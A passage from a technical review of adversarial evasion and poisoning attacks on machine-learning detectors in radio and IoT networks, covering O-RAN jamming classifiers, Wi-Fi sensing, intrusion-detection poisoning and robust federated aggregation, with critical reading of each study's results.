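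LoRa is a long-range, low-power radio technique for sensors. Sagduyu and Erpek (2024), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense for LoRa Device Identification and Authentication*, trained small neural networks to tell legitimate LoRa transmitters from rogue ones by their signals. The legitimate signals came from two real devices recorded outdoors from five metres away, and the researchers generated the rogue signals statistically to imitate them. The networks were 97.0% and 97.6% accurate.

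In Sagduyu and Erpek's study, the attacker uses the model's gradients to compute a small disturbance to add to the signal. They report that this can reduce accuracy sharply, but that a disturbance made for one model can lose much of its effect on another. The test covers device authentication with two transmitters, and the models do not analyze LoRaWAN traffic. An intruder who evaded this check would pass for a known device, though a separate detector might still flag its later activity.

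## Attacks on detectors in mobile networks and on radio signals

Most of the detectors discussed so far analyze traffic records. Detectors inside a mobile network often analyze the radio link, either as a spectrogram (a picture of signal strength by time and frequency) or as a few performance measurements such as the error rate. Their output can also go straight to the base station. If the base station acts on a wrong classification, it may be using unsuitable radio settings within a second, whereas a gateway that misses a port scan keeps forwarding traffic as before.

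The main example is an O-RAN xApp that classifies interference by checking the uplink, the signal from phones to the base station, for signs of jamming. Overlapping groups of researchers attacked versions of it in three studies between 2023 and 2025.

### From measurement to radio settings

Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, built a small LTE/5G network with one base station, one user device, a jammer and a near-real-time controller. The base station buffers raw radio samples, and the controller requests the last 10 milliseconds of them, about 614,000 bytes. A processing service turns these samples into a spectrogram of 128 by 128 pixels and stores it in a database that all the xApps share. The classifier checks the newest spectrogram for interference, and the controller sends the base station an instruction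 based on the result.

The instruction concerns the modulation and coding scheme, which determines how much data each transmission carries. A dense scheme is fast on a clean link but causes errors on a noisy one. The base station uses the densest scheme available unless the classifier detects jamming, in which case it switches to an adaptive mode that slows down when the link is poor. So if the classifier misses a jammer, the device keeps sending data faster than the link can carry it.

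A second version of the classifier replaces the picture with four measurements: the signal-to-interference-and-noise ratio, the bitrate, the share of data blocks that arrive with errors, and the current modulation and coding scheme. The four measurements take up 20 bytes, which makes the whole loop about ten times as fast.

| Step | Spectrogram version | Measurement version |
|---|---|---|
| Receive data from the base station | 272.0 ms | 52.4 ms |
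| Forward data for processing | 132.7 ms | 0.02 ms |
| Process and store | 97.0 ms | 1.1 ms |
| Run the model | 44.0 ms | 2.4 ms |
| Send the decision | 0.03 ms | 0.01 ms |
| Total | 545.7 ms | 55.8 ms |

Both versions meet the controller's limit of one second. But the measurement version bases each decision on 15 consecutive sets of readings, taken 0.5 to 1 second apart, so its input covers roughly 7 to 14 seconds. Just after a jammer starts, most of those readings still describe a clean link. The 55.8 milliseconds do not include the wait for enough readings from the jammed link, much as the computing time on the Siemens gateway did not include the wait for a flow to end.

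### The first two studies, with full knowledge of the model

Sapavath, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN*, used a classifier that also identified the type of interference, which determined the base station's response. The base station switched to a lower modulation scheme against a chirp (interference that sweeps across frequencies), hopped to another frequency against a continuous tone, and did nothing if the signal was clean. A malicious xApp with full knowledge of the model altered the stored images that the classifier took as input. On simulated signals, a multi-step gradient attack that changed each pixel by up to 4% cut accuracy from 99.9% to zero. A weaker one-step attack reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing.

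The classifier often mistook other signals for chirps, so the base station changed its modulation scheme when it shouldn't have and lost more bits. Average network capacity also fell. These network effects were calculated in a MATLAB simulation because the public recordings of real interference did not include the necessary signal strengths.

Chiejina and colleagues used real transmissions instead of a simulation, and their attacker also knew the whole model. A perturbation (a deliberate change to the input) of size 0.1 reduced accuracy from 98% to 0% for spectrograms and from 97.9% to 3.7% for measurements. The researchers suggest that spectrograms are easier to attack because they are larger. A spectrogram has 16,384 pixels, compared with only 60 inputs for the measurements, so many tiny changes can add up, as they did in the linear model earlier.

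The attack's stated aim was to make the classifier label jammed signals as clean. This alone would leave clean records correctly classified, so accuracy on a test set split evenly between the two classes could not fall below about 50%. The 0% accuracy therefore means that either the test counted only jammed records or the attack also turned clean records into false alarms.

In the live test, the device uploaded data for three minutes, with the jammer on for the second half. Throughput fell and the block error rate rose under both the one-step and the five-step attack. The researchers plotted the full distribution of each measure and did not report an average loss. They used strong jamming so that missed detections would do serious harm, and a weaker jammer would presumably have done less.

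The one-step attack did slightly more damage than the five-step attack, which is normally stronger. The researchers attribute this to the five-step attack taking longer to alter the newest record, so the classifier may read that record before the attack has changed it.

### The 2025 black-box study

*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* drops the assumption that the attacker knows the model. The malicious xApp reads the classifier's inputs and decisions and uses them to train a surrogate model. For the spectrogram version, it observed 3,000 images. The attack is black-box only because the xApp doesn't know the model's design and parameters, and it still receives much more feedback than an outsider would.

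The researchers tested perturbations tailored to each picture and universal ones, which apply the same change to every picture. They built both kinds from several surrogates, including DenseNet (a large image classifier) and MobileNet (a lighter one). The figures below are the target classifier's accuracy under the one-step gradient method.

| Perturbation size | Tailored, from DenseNet | Universal, from DenseNet | Universal, from MobileNet |
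|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 91.8% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.1 | 87.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| 0.2 | 66.2% | 89.2% | 92.7% |
| 0.3 | 39.8% | 74.5% | 84.7% |
| 0.5 | 22.1% | 37.3% | 59.8% |

The most effective universal perturbation made with a different type of model cut accuracy to about 37%, worse than guessing between the two classes, but only at the largest size tested, 0.5. At 0.1, the size that had reduced accuracy to zero in the 2024 white-box test, it had almost no effect. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the reported distances suggest, a limit of 0.5 allows a pixel to change by half its range, although the average change was only about 0.16.

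Surrogates that agreed more often with the target classifier did not always produce stronger attacks. DenseNet agreed with the target on 99.6% of ordinary pictures, slightly more than a surrogate that shared the target's architecture. At perturbation size 0.1, tailored perturbations from the same-architecture surrogate cut the target's accuracy to 22.0%, while those from DenseNet left it at 87.2%. A single-layer surrogate agreed with the target only 62.3% of the time, but at the largest size its universal perturbation did more damage than one from ResNet, a deep network that agreed 98.8% of the time. Two models can classify ordinary inputs the same way and still have different decision boundaries.

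The researchers describe their black-box attack as comparable to the earlier white-box attack, needing a perturbation only 0.09 larger. That is fair for universal perturbations, but knowing the architecture made a large difference for tailored ones.

### The one-second limit

The tailored perturbations look stronger in the table, but most were too slow to use. Computing each one took 1.4 seconds with MobileNet and 4 seconds with DenseNet, so the attack would have missed 64.5% and 87.5% of the pictures. These percentages imply a new picture about every half second, which fits the loop time that Chiejina and colleagues measured. A universal perturbation is computed in advance, so it adds almost no delay.

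The researchers therefore used MobileNet for the live network test. The universal perturbation made the classifier miss the jamming, and the base station stayed on a fixed modulation scheme. Errors rose and throughput fell. The tailored attack had less consistent effects because the classifier often received an unaltered image and classified it correctly. The 37% accuracy came from a different surrogate, so the throughput loss in the live test doesn't show what happens to a network when accuracy falls to 37%.

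The time limit alone is a weak defence. It hindered these surrogate models on the researchers' hardware, but the attacks in the 2024 study computed their perturbations from the small target network and still damaged a live connection.

Time matters even less for rApps, which may take minutes or hours to make a decision. The 2025 study also attacked a power-saving rApp that switches cells off when demand is low. In a network emulator, the attack made it switch off two of six capacity cells at the busiest time, and download throughput dropped as their users crowded onto the remaining cell. This model manages energy use and does not detect attacks, but the result shows that a wrong output can directly affect service.

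### Why the two tests of defences disagree

Chiejina and colleagues defended the classifier with distillation. They trained one network, the teacher, to give softened probabilities, and a second network of the same design to imitate it. For a class $i$ with raw score $z_i$, the probability is

$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where a higher temperature $T$ makes the probabilities more even. Imitating these softer outputs is supposed to give the second network smoother decision boundaries. Under attack, distillation restored accuracy to 96% for spectrograms and 98.3% for measurements. Adversarial training (training on correctly labelled manipulated examples) helped the measurement version somewhat but did little for spectrograms.

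The 2025 study found the opposite ranking. Its attack got past both defences, but adversarial training raised the average change it needed by 0.16 over the undefended model, while distillation raised it by only 0.05.

Differences in training probably explain much of the disagreement. The 2024 team generated its manipulated examples at a single small size, 0.02, and then tested attacks up to 0.1. The 2025 team used seven sizes, up to 0.5, and generated the examples from the same surrogate model as the attacker, which gave adversarial training an unusually good chance of working. The 2025 team also believes that distillation mainly weakens the gradients an attacker would use, and that an attacker with a good surrogate can use the surrogate's gradients instead. Vassilev and colleagues reported the same failure in other defences that obscured gradients. The 98.3% is therefore evidence that the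 defence works against the attacks Chiejina and colleagues ran, but little evidence that it would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

### Access to the shared database

In all three studies, a malicious application can change the data that the classifier reads. This is a feature-space attack, written $M(F(x)+e)$ in the earlier notation. Such an attack is more plausible in O-RAN than on an ordinary gateway, because applications from different vendors can use the database that holds the processed data.

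It is still a strong assumption, because the operator has to admit the application and let it both read and write the relevant data. According to the 2025 study, this could happen if a vendor hid malicious code that passed the installation checks, an attacker compromised an honest vendor, or an operator granted overly broad permissions. Most controllers also don't monitor applications after installation.

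The study cites security failures at Virgin Media O2, NTT Com and SK Telecom as evidence that such lapses are realistic. These incidents show that telecoms companies leave systems exposed, but none involved an application altering radio measurements. In the testbeds, the researchers set up the shared database themselves and gave the malicious application access to it, so their results measure the harm after a compromise but not its likelihood.

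An application with write access might not need a subtle perturbation, since it could simply falsify the readings. Chiejina and colleagues note that a person could see the difference in a spectrogram altered by only 0.03, but no person looks at these pictures. The size of the change matters only if something checks the stored data. Limiting third-party applications to read-only access to the measurements would prevent this attack however fragile the classifier was, provided the operator enforced the limit.

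### An attacker who controls only a phone

In *Wild Networks*, Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker with much weaker access, an ordinary subscriber with one or more devices. This attacker guesses some of the features the network uses and changes how the devices behave, but can't alter the data once the network has received it. In the earlier notation, this is $M(F(x+e))$.

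The attacker is called "myopic" because it sees only its own devices. It does not see the model's output, and it can learn little from the network's response, which also depends on other users and on conditions inside the network. It therefore has to guess which changes will do damage. It aims to harm the operator, which may owe penalties if it fails to deliver the service quality in its contracts.

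The researchers tested six models on public data. They altered the recorded or simulated data to mimic the effects of a subscriber's actions, then recalculated the features. Two of the models assign users to slices, which are virtual networks with their own share of resources.

| Task of the model | What the attacker changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Assign traffic flows to slices | Packets and bytes sent by six devices | Strong for three devices, slight for the others |
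| Predict channel quality from current measurements | Signal strength, or packets and bytes | Large loss from changed signal strength, none from packets or bytes alone |
| Predict channel quality from past reports | One false report a minute | Errors accumulate over ten minutes |
| Recognise a signal's modulation | Random noise | Severe at high intensity |
| Allocate transmission power | The reported location of one device | Other devices in the cell lose 3–20% of their spectral efficiency |
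| Assign devices to slices from network settings | Hour and day of use | None |

The attacks were usually weaker than those by attackers with more access. For modulation recognition, the researchers found that a published white-box attack did far more damage to the same neural network than their random noise. But in power allocation, one device with a false location caused about as much harm to its worst-affected neighbour as an earlier black-box attacker who could move all 20 devices. That attacker moved the devices by only centimetres, so the two attacks didn't involve equal effort.

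The power-allocation model gave the right output for the location it received, but that location was false, so making the model more robust to small input changes would not fix the problem. Checking the reported position would help, although Apruzzese and colleagues warn that such checks are resource-intensive and could cancel out the time saved by using a model.

Distillation didn't protect the flow-based slicing model. Adversarial training and removing the affected features both stopped the attacks on the second model with almost no loss of accuracy, but the defender had to predict which features the attacker would change.

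Every attack on the sixth model failed because the attacker could influence only the time of use. The inputs that mattered, such as the maximum delay allowed for a packet, came from the operator's settings. The model's accuracy was perfect before the attack, which suggests that those settings almost determined the right answer.

These were network-management models, not intrusion detectors. The sixth design would be hard to copy in an intrusion detector, because detection depends on what a device does, and the device's owner controls much of that. The first model is the closest to an intrusion detector, since it uses the same kind of flow records as many detectors. Its uneven results fit elShehaby and Matrawy's doubts about blind attacks.

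### Fading, noise and timing

An attacker outside the network has to send any manipulated signal through the air, and the signal that arrives differs from the one transmitted. Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues (2020), in *Hacking the Waveform*, write the received signal as

$$z = h \ast x + w,$$

where $x$ is the transmitted signal, $h$ describes how the channel weakens, delays and overlaps copies of it, and $w$ is noise. The symbol $\ast$ stands for convolution, which adds up the delayed copies. If the attacker tries to disturb someone else's transmission, the receiver gets the sum of two signals that have travelled along different paths.

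Fading, the change in a signal's strength and phase as its reflected copies reinforce or cancel one another, can reverse the effect of a carefully shaped disturbance. At 2.4 GHz the wavelength is 12.5 centimetres, so a path about 6 centimetres longer turns peaks into troughs. In a linear model, a disturbance meant to lower the detector's score by 0.1 would then raise it by 0.1. People walking through a room constantly change these paths.

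Noise can mask a small disturbance, but a large one may damage the message. An attacker who wants the receiver to accept the transmission must avoid that damage, because a receiver discards packets it can't decode. Timing is also difficult, because a change computed for one part of a signal may have little effect on another, and the attacker can't count on the two transmissions lining up exactly.

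Restuccia and colleagues tested a neural network that used tiny imperfections in radio circuits to identify which of five radios had sent a signal, and it was right 59% of the time. When other radios transmitted their own signals, the network mistook them for the radio they were meant to imitate 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Playing back recordings of the genuine radios raised this to only 30%, because the recordings passed through the channel again on their way to the receiver.

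A more elaborate attack reached 97% on the same testbed. It used the classifier's response to each transmission to learn how to alter its signal, so it could adapt to the channel as well as to the model. But it received the classifier's score for every radio it might be imitating. The paper suggests that an attacker could get simpler feedback by watching whether the receiver acknowledges a packet. That feedback would be much less informative, so the 97% doesn't show how well the attack would work with it.

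The researchers also simulated fading for a model that recognised 24 kinds of modulation with 60% accuracy. Their white-box attack cut accuracy to about a third of its original value without fading, but only to about half with fading and a strong signal.

### Wi-Fi sensing in 2025 and 2026

More recent evidence comes from Wi-Fi sensing, which uses changes in a radio channel to recognise movement, gestures or a person's gait. A Wi-Fi receiver already estimates the channel to decode data. It compares the reference symbols it receives with their known values and calculates how much the channel has weakened each part of the frequency band and shifted its phase. Sensing models take these estimates, called channel state information, as input.

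*Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025) compared small and large models on three public datasets. The small models were as accurate as the large ones on normal data but markedly less robust to attack. This is a concern for access points and gateways, which often need small models.

The study also compared unrestricted perturbations with ones designed to be physically possible, which had to preserve the correlations in real channel measurements across time, frequency and antennas. The restricted perturbations succeeded much less often, which supports the view that feature-space results exaggerate what an attacker could achieve over the air. Adversarial training made both small and large models more robust, with a moderate loss of accuracy on normal data.

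In June 2026, Shahriar, Wang and colleagues presented NoiFi in *Noise, Why Can't You Bend?* The system tries to detect the manipulation instead of making the sensing model withstand it. It relies on the fact that shuffling destroys the pattern that makes a perturbation computed from a model's gradients work, while natural noise remains natural noise when shuffled.

NoiFi uses a small neural network to separate the likely noise from the rest of a measurement. It shuffles that noise in several ways and passes the original and the shuffled versions through the sensing model. NoiFi flags an attack if the model's internal responses to the shuffled versions are far from its response to the original, and otherwise treats the noise as natural.

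On two Wi-Fi datasets, NoiFi had an AUROC between 0.96 and 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal input. NoiFi took 10 milliseconds per input. The researchers also report almost no false positives, which matters more than the AUROC when attacks are rare. NoiFi also did well against attacks designed with the defence in mind.

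NoiFi requires the defender to have full access to the sensing model and a small set of clean recordings that covers every class. The attacker must not have tampered with the recordings or the network that separates the noise. NoiFi also relies on a pattern that gradient-based methods leave. A myopic attacker who reports a false location or adds random noise does not leave this pattern, and most of the crude tricks that Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues found on phishing pages would not leave it either. NoiFi may therefore work best against gradient-based attackers, for whom there is the least evidence outside laboratories.

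### From radio models to intrusion detection

The O-RAN interference classifier is the closest of these models to an intrusion detector, because it looks for a hostile act and an attacker benefits when it misses one. The studies of it are good evidence that an attacker who can edit a detector's inputs can fool it even if it is highly accurate on ordinary signals, and that its errors can harm a live network. They are weaker evidence about an outsider with a transmitter. The jamming in the 2024 and 2025 tests was a real radio signal, but the perturbation that hid it was made by editing a database. An outsider would have to send the perturbation over the radio channel without seeing the classifier's output, and none of the three studies measured how often that would succeed.

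The success rates for radio identification and Wi-Fi sensing apply even less directly to intrusion detection. A gesture-recognition model takes different input from a model that detects password guessing in flow records. The effect of physical limits probably does apply, since a detector that uses raw radio measurements would receive signals through the same fading and noise.

Radio conditions can also make a detector fail when no one is trying to fool its model. Rahman, Hossen and colleagues (2025), in *SAJD*, tested a jamming detector for O-RAN under changing noise and interference levels. A fixed model lost accuracy in conditions it had not seen in training. Their own system stayed highly accurate throughout a 12-minute test by retraining itself on new measurements. It labels these measurements automatically by grouping signal-to-noise readings into two clusters, interference and normal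 operation. But a jammer affects the signal-to-noise ratio, so it has some influence over the labels used for retraining. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the system may be vulnerable to data poisoning and leave that question to future work.

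## Poisoned training data and shared models

Rahman and colleagues' jamming detector retrains on radio measurements that a jammer can influence. Many edge detectors have a similar weakness because they learn from networks that intruders also use. Poisoning, which corrupts training data or model updates, requires different access from evasion. The attacker needs to get corrupted data or updates into the training process, but doesn't need to see the detector's alerts or know its gradients.

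### Where the training data come from

Most detectors first learn from recorded traffic, either the manufacturer's own or a public dataset. Some later learn from traffic that the gateway collects on site, which outsiders can influence most easily. Anyone with a device on the network adds to this traffic, including a guest with a phone or an intruder who has taken over a camera. On Wi-Fi, a stranger within radio range can send frames without joining the network.

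Labels are usually harder for an attacker to reach. The creators of a staged dataset know which traffic was hostile, but an operator who retrains on live traffic has to rely on analysts, existing rules or the detector's own output to label it. If software assigns the labels, an attacker whose hostile traffic passes as benign gets it mislabeled without altering any files. Many anomaly detectors use no labels and treat all the traffic they collect as normal, so the attacker only needs to get hostile traffic into the collected data without raising an alarm.

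To tamper with a public dataset, an attacker would have to alter the hosted copy or persuade people to download a different one. Comparing the altered dataset with an older copy would expose the change. A pretrained model is harder to check because its weights don't show what data produced them, and a manufacturer could copy a poisoned model onto every device it ships. The experiments below cover altered training records, tampering with a detector's stored examples, and harmful updates from other devices, but not poisoned public datasets or pretrained models.

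### Four models trained on poisoned IoT data

*Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* (Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues, April 2026) compared four models. Two were ensembles of decision trees, a random forest and a gradient boosting machine. The others were a neural network and logistic regression, which scores a record with a weighted sum, like the toy detector earlier. The study used between 1 million and 2.2 million records from each of three datasets: Edge-IIoTset, CICIoT2023 (105 devices and 33 types of attack) and N-BaIoT (devices infected with the Mirai and Bashlite botnets).

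The researchers altered the data in four ways and retrained the models each time.

| Poisoning | What changes | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Labels | Accuracy down by up to 40%, worst for logistic regression and the neural network |
| Outlier injection | Extreme or noisy values enter the data | Serious for the same two models on CICIoT2023 |
| Feature impersonation | Hostile records take on benign-looking values | Sharp losses for the same two models on CICIoT2023, little effect on the other datasets |
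| Synthetic outliers | Invented abnormal records enter the data | Moderate loss for logistic regression on CICIoT2023, little effect elsewhere |

The paper gives no contamination rate for any of these tests, so the 40% loss is hard to interpret. It would be alarming if the attacker had changed one label in a hundred, but unsurprising if half the labels were wrong. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the test records stayed clean. If the researchers poisoned the whole dataset before splitting it, some test labels were wrong too, and even a detector that had learned correctly would have scored lower.

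The comparison between models is more useful, provided all four received the same altered data. The two tree ensembles lost less performance than the others under every type of poisoning. A plausible explanation for the random forest is that each tree learns from a different sample, so voting cancels many scattered errors. Voting helps less if the wrong labels all bias the trees toward the same error.

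In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) tested five tree-based models that keep learning as IoT traffic arrives, and flipped either 40% or all of the training labels. With 40% flipped, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 19.1% for one ensemble, from 93.6% to 28.6% for another, and from 94.2% to 83.9% for a third. The other two models, both single trees, stayed at 94.2%.

Those two models were probably not detecting anything, even though they look robust. Their precision of 88.8% and F1 of 91.4% match those of a program that gives every record the same label and is right 94.2% of the time. The third ensemble had the same scores before the attack. With every label flipped, four of the five models dropped to 5.8%, the score for always giving the other label. The study is therefore weak evidence of how much poisoning a working detector can withstand.

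Adding random noise to the features did less harm, and its effect followed no clear pattern. The first ensemble fell to 60.7% accuracy with noise in 40% of the records, but reached 94.2% with noise in all of them.

### General damage, blind spots and backdoors

An operator will probably notice a detector that has lost 40% of its accuracy. A targeted attack is harder to notice because it makes the detector miss one kind of intrusion and changes few of its other decisions. If password guessing makes up 2% of the attack records, a detector that misses all of it can still have a detection rate of 98%.

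In *WeiDetect*, Sameera K. M., Vinod P. and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks on network traffic from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and a second dataset. Several participants trained a shared detector, and up to a third of them poisoned the records of chosen classes. The researchers' defence raised the detection rate for the targeted class by up to 70% compared with existing defences, but raised the overall F1 by only 1% to 14%. An operator watching only the overall score could easily underestimate the damage to one class.

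A backdoor is harder still to notice, because the detector errs only when the attacker's trigger is present. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) compares a backdoor with open sabotage of the same detector. The detector learns new attacks in stages and mixes stored examples of old ones into each round of training so that it doesn't forget them. The store holds 1%, 5% or 10% of the flows in each class. The attacker can rewrite the stored examples but can't alter the model directly. The data came from CICIDS2017, a dataset of traffic from a simulated office network. Macro-F1 in the table is the average of the F1 scores for each class, with rare classes counting as much as common ones.

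| Stored examples | Overall accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.95% | 0.996 |
| Every label wrong | 0.5% | 0.21–0.22 |
| Backdoor planted | 97.8–99.9% | 0.89–0.97 |

In six of nine tests, the backdoored detector classified between 95% and 100% of the attack flows that carried the trigger as benign. The results of the other three tests are unusable because they gave success rates above 100%, which Ariffin and colleagues attribute to their method of estimating the rate.

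At the 1% setting in the sabotage experiment, the store held 1% of the data and the attacker flipped every label in it. The resulting accuracy of 0.5% was about what the model scored with no store, so the attack mainly cancelled the benefit of having one.

In these tests, benign traffic appeared in only the first of the four training stages. When Ariffin and colleagues included it in every stage, as would happen on a real network, the model without a store kept 77% accuracy, mostly by recognising benign flows. They did not poison the store in that setting, where poisoning might do less damage.

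### How federated learning combines updates

Federated learning lets a participant influence detectors on networks it has never joined. In each round, the server sends out the shared model, the gateways train copies of it on local traffic, and the server combines the updates they return. For that last step, most systems use federated averaging, according to Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey of more than 200 papers. If gateway $i$ trained on $n_i$ records and returned the model $w_i$, the new shared model is

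$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\,w_i,$$

where $n$ is the total number of records. A gateway with twice as many records has twice the influence. The server never sees the traffic, which protects the users' privacy but also prevents it from checking whether the records or labels were genuine.

### One outlier among ten gateways

Suppose ten gateways have the same number of records, and each reports a change to the same model weight. Nine of them report 0.17, 0.18, 0.19, 0.20, 0.20, 0.21, 0.22, 0.23 and 0.24. The table shows how the tenth gateway's value affects the result.

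| Tenth gateway | Its value | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.16 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Compromised | 5.00 | 0.684 | 0.205 |
| Honest but unusual | 1.20 | 0.304 | 0.205 |

One compromised gateway more than triples the mean but moves the median by only 0.005. The median depends on the middle of the sorted list, so the attacker would gain nothing by sending 500 instead of 5.

The last row shows the drawback of using the median. Perhaps the tenth gateway guards a factory whose machines use a protocol that no other site uses, and its value of 1.20 reflects real attacks on that protocol. The median is still 0.205, as it was with the attacker, so the shared model learns almost nothing from the factory.

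Other robust rules make similar trade-offs. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Dropping one from each end gives 0.209 for both the attacker and the factory. Krum compares whole updates instead of single weights and keeps the one closest to its nearest neighbours, while multi-Krum averages several such updates. *PoCQ* (2026) points out that Krum and the trimmed mean both need to know the number of attackers, which an operator can only guess.

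### Poisoning through household devices, 2020

In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020) showed that an attacker could poison a federated model by controlling only ordinary household devices. Researchers had usually assumed that the attacker would have to take over some of the participants in training. In the system they studied, each home's Wi-Fi gateway learns the normal traffic of each type of device, and a server averages the gateways' models. The attacker controls a camera or smart plug in some of the homes and has it send small amounts of malicious traffic during training. If the detector raises no alarm, the gateway learns this traffic as normal.

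The researchers call the result a backdoor, but in NIST's terms it is closer to targeted poisoning, because the shared model accepts the malware's traffic without a separate trigger.

One study tested a poisoning attack on a shared model, using recordings from 46 devices and traffic from the Mirai botnet. In one simulation with 100 gateways, the model accepted all of the malicious traffic when 20% of the gateways had a compromised device behind them. It still classified all of the benign traffic correctly, so a test on benign traffic alone would not have revealed the attack.

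Two types of defence did not reliably stop the attack. One sorted the models into two groups by similarity and discarded the smaller group, but worked only when the attacker injected relatively large amounts of traffic. The other limited the size of each update and added random noise. The attack still succeeded at the highest noise level, where the detector recognised only 94.2% of the benign traffic.

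The study assumed an attacker who knew exactly how the detector worked, and it divided existing recordings among simulated gateways instead of poisoning data in real homes. Its lasting contribution is the threat model, which implies that securing the gateways is not enough if they learn from unsecured devices.

### When averaging dilutes the poison

The attack was weaker when few homes had a compromised device. With 5% of the gateways affected or fewer, the shared model no longer accepted all of the malicious traffic. Averaging by itself explains some of this. If $m$ of $n$ equally weighted gateways each shift a value by $\Delta$, the mean moves by

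$$\frac{m\,\Delta}{n}.$$

In the example above, a tenth gateway that sent 0.40 instead of 0.16 would move the mean only from 0.200 to 0.224. With a thousand gateways, the same change by one gateway would move the mean by only 0.00024.

Dilution therefore depends on the size of the shift as well as the number of attackers. An attacker who can only add bad training records usually produces an update of fairly normal size. One who controls the gateway can send any values, including ones large enough to outweigh those from any number of honest gateways. This helps explain why poisoned data had little effect on the shared model's accuracy in several studies cited in *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026), a study of federated classifiers in general. *XFED* concentrates on attackers who alter the update itself.

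Even those attackers typically need to control about 20% of the participants, according to earlier work that Mouri and colleagues cite. That means 200,000 devices in a system with a million, but only two compromised sites in a federation of ten factories.

*BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a shared model dilutes the effect of poisoned network-traffic data. Three participants each trained a random forest of 100 trees on CICIDS2017, and one of them flipped up to 60% of its labels. The shared detector's accuracy never fell by more than 0.02 percentage points from 99.96%. The accuracy of the attacker's own forest fell to 97.65% with 40% of its labels flipped and to 84.33% with 60%.

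The server pooled all 300 trees and let them vote instead of averaging the models, so the 200 unpoisoned trees could always outvote the attacker's 100. Muallem and colleagues expect poisoning to do more harm under ordinary averaging. The 84.33% figure is also hard to explain, because a forest trained on mostly reversed labels should be wrong most of the time. The experiment ran only once, so it is better evidence for the general idea of dilution than for any particular number.

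A poisoned detector can also miss particular attacks even when its overall accuracy barely changes. The shared detector in the 2020 study still classified all benign traffic correctly while it accepted the malware. Training runs for many rounds, so an attacker can repeat a small contribution until it works. In one of that study's tests, the detector took three rounds to accept all of the malicious traffic.

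### Robust aggregation on network traffic

Plain averaging does badly when attackers can send any update they like. In *PVBRF-ID*, Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026) divided Edge-IIoTset among ten simulated oilfield sites with different mixes of traffic and trained a shared detector for 15 classes. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds, which makes it one of the more reliable tests on traffic data.

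With no attack, averaging gave a macro-F1 of 0.706. The score fell to 0.091 when the compromised sites reversed the direction of their updates, and to 0.046 against an attacker who controlled 30% of the sites and adapted to the defence. Multi-Krum scored about 0.69 against the adaptive attacker, but it systematically excluded honest sites with atypical traffic, which is the factory's problem in the example above.

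Aljumaily and colleagues tried to avoid this by giving the server a small set of clean traffic, for example from a testbed. The server computes an update from this set and rejects any site whose update is far larger than its own or points in a very different direction. The rule scored 0.708 without an attack, 0.696 against reversed updates and 0.641 against the adaptive attacker. With a suitable size limit, it did not systematically exclude the unusual sites.

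The clean set was essential. When the researchers instead compared each update with the previous round's combined result, the adaptive attacker gradually steered that result, and macro-F1 fell to 0.012. Even with the clean set, backdoored updates passed the test.

A server normally has to read updates to check them, which weakens the privacy federated learning is supposed to provide. Aljumaily and colleagues could largely reconstruct each site's mix of traffic types from readable updates, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values. Encrypting the updates prevents this but also hides the evidence of poisoning. Their system splits each update between two servers, which can jointly determine only whether to accept it. The scheme fails if the two servers collude.

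Other recent work supports the finding that robust rules work less well when sites differ. Sameera K. M. and colleagues observe that existing rules become less effective as participants' traffic becomes less alike. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *FAROS* that a filter sensitive enough to catch a stealthy backdoor may also reject honest participants with unusual data. In *FedTether*, a study of federated learning on IoT devices, Al-Masri (2026) reports that averaging fails under very large malicious updates, while Krum, the median and the trimmed mean lose accuracy when the devices' data differ.

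Treating an honest but unusual network as an outlier matters more at the edge than in many other settings, because the networks there can differ widely. One gateway may serve a flat with a television and two phones, and another a clinic full of medical sensors. If a robust aggregation rule treats the clinic as an outlier, the shared detector will be least accurate on the clinic's network, where an intrusion could do the most harm.

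### Results from image data

Much of the evidence on federated poisoning comes from data other than network traffic. In *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) review the standard benchmarks for federated learning, which are mostly images, text and citation graphs. None of the benchmarks they profile contains network traffic. They also warn that MNIST, a popular dataset of handwritten digits, can make methods look more general than they are.

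In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested backdoor defences on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, against an unusually strong attacker. The attacker knew which defence the server used and saw every honest update before sending its own. It defeated 13 defences by controlling at most four of the 20 participants, and in some cases only one.

Fenaux and colleagues explain the failures by the distance between malicious and honest updates. Filters and robust rules catch distant updates but miss close ones. Briefly retraining the shared model on clean data removes the weak backdoors that close updates leave, but not strong ones. Each type of defence therefore stops attacks that the other misses, and the best combinations of the two withstood the same attacker in every setting the researchers tried.

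The distance calculations should apply to any neural network, and Aljumaily and colleagues also found that backdoors could pass a filter when the data was network traffic. The exact numbers may not carry over from images to traffic, because a trigger in traffic has to survive feature extraction and leave the attack working, while one in a photograph can be just a white square in the corner. There is also no published basis here for assuming that the combined defence would work as well on ten dissimilar networks as on 20 shares of one image collection.

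### Retraining against evasion and poisoning

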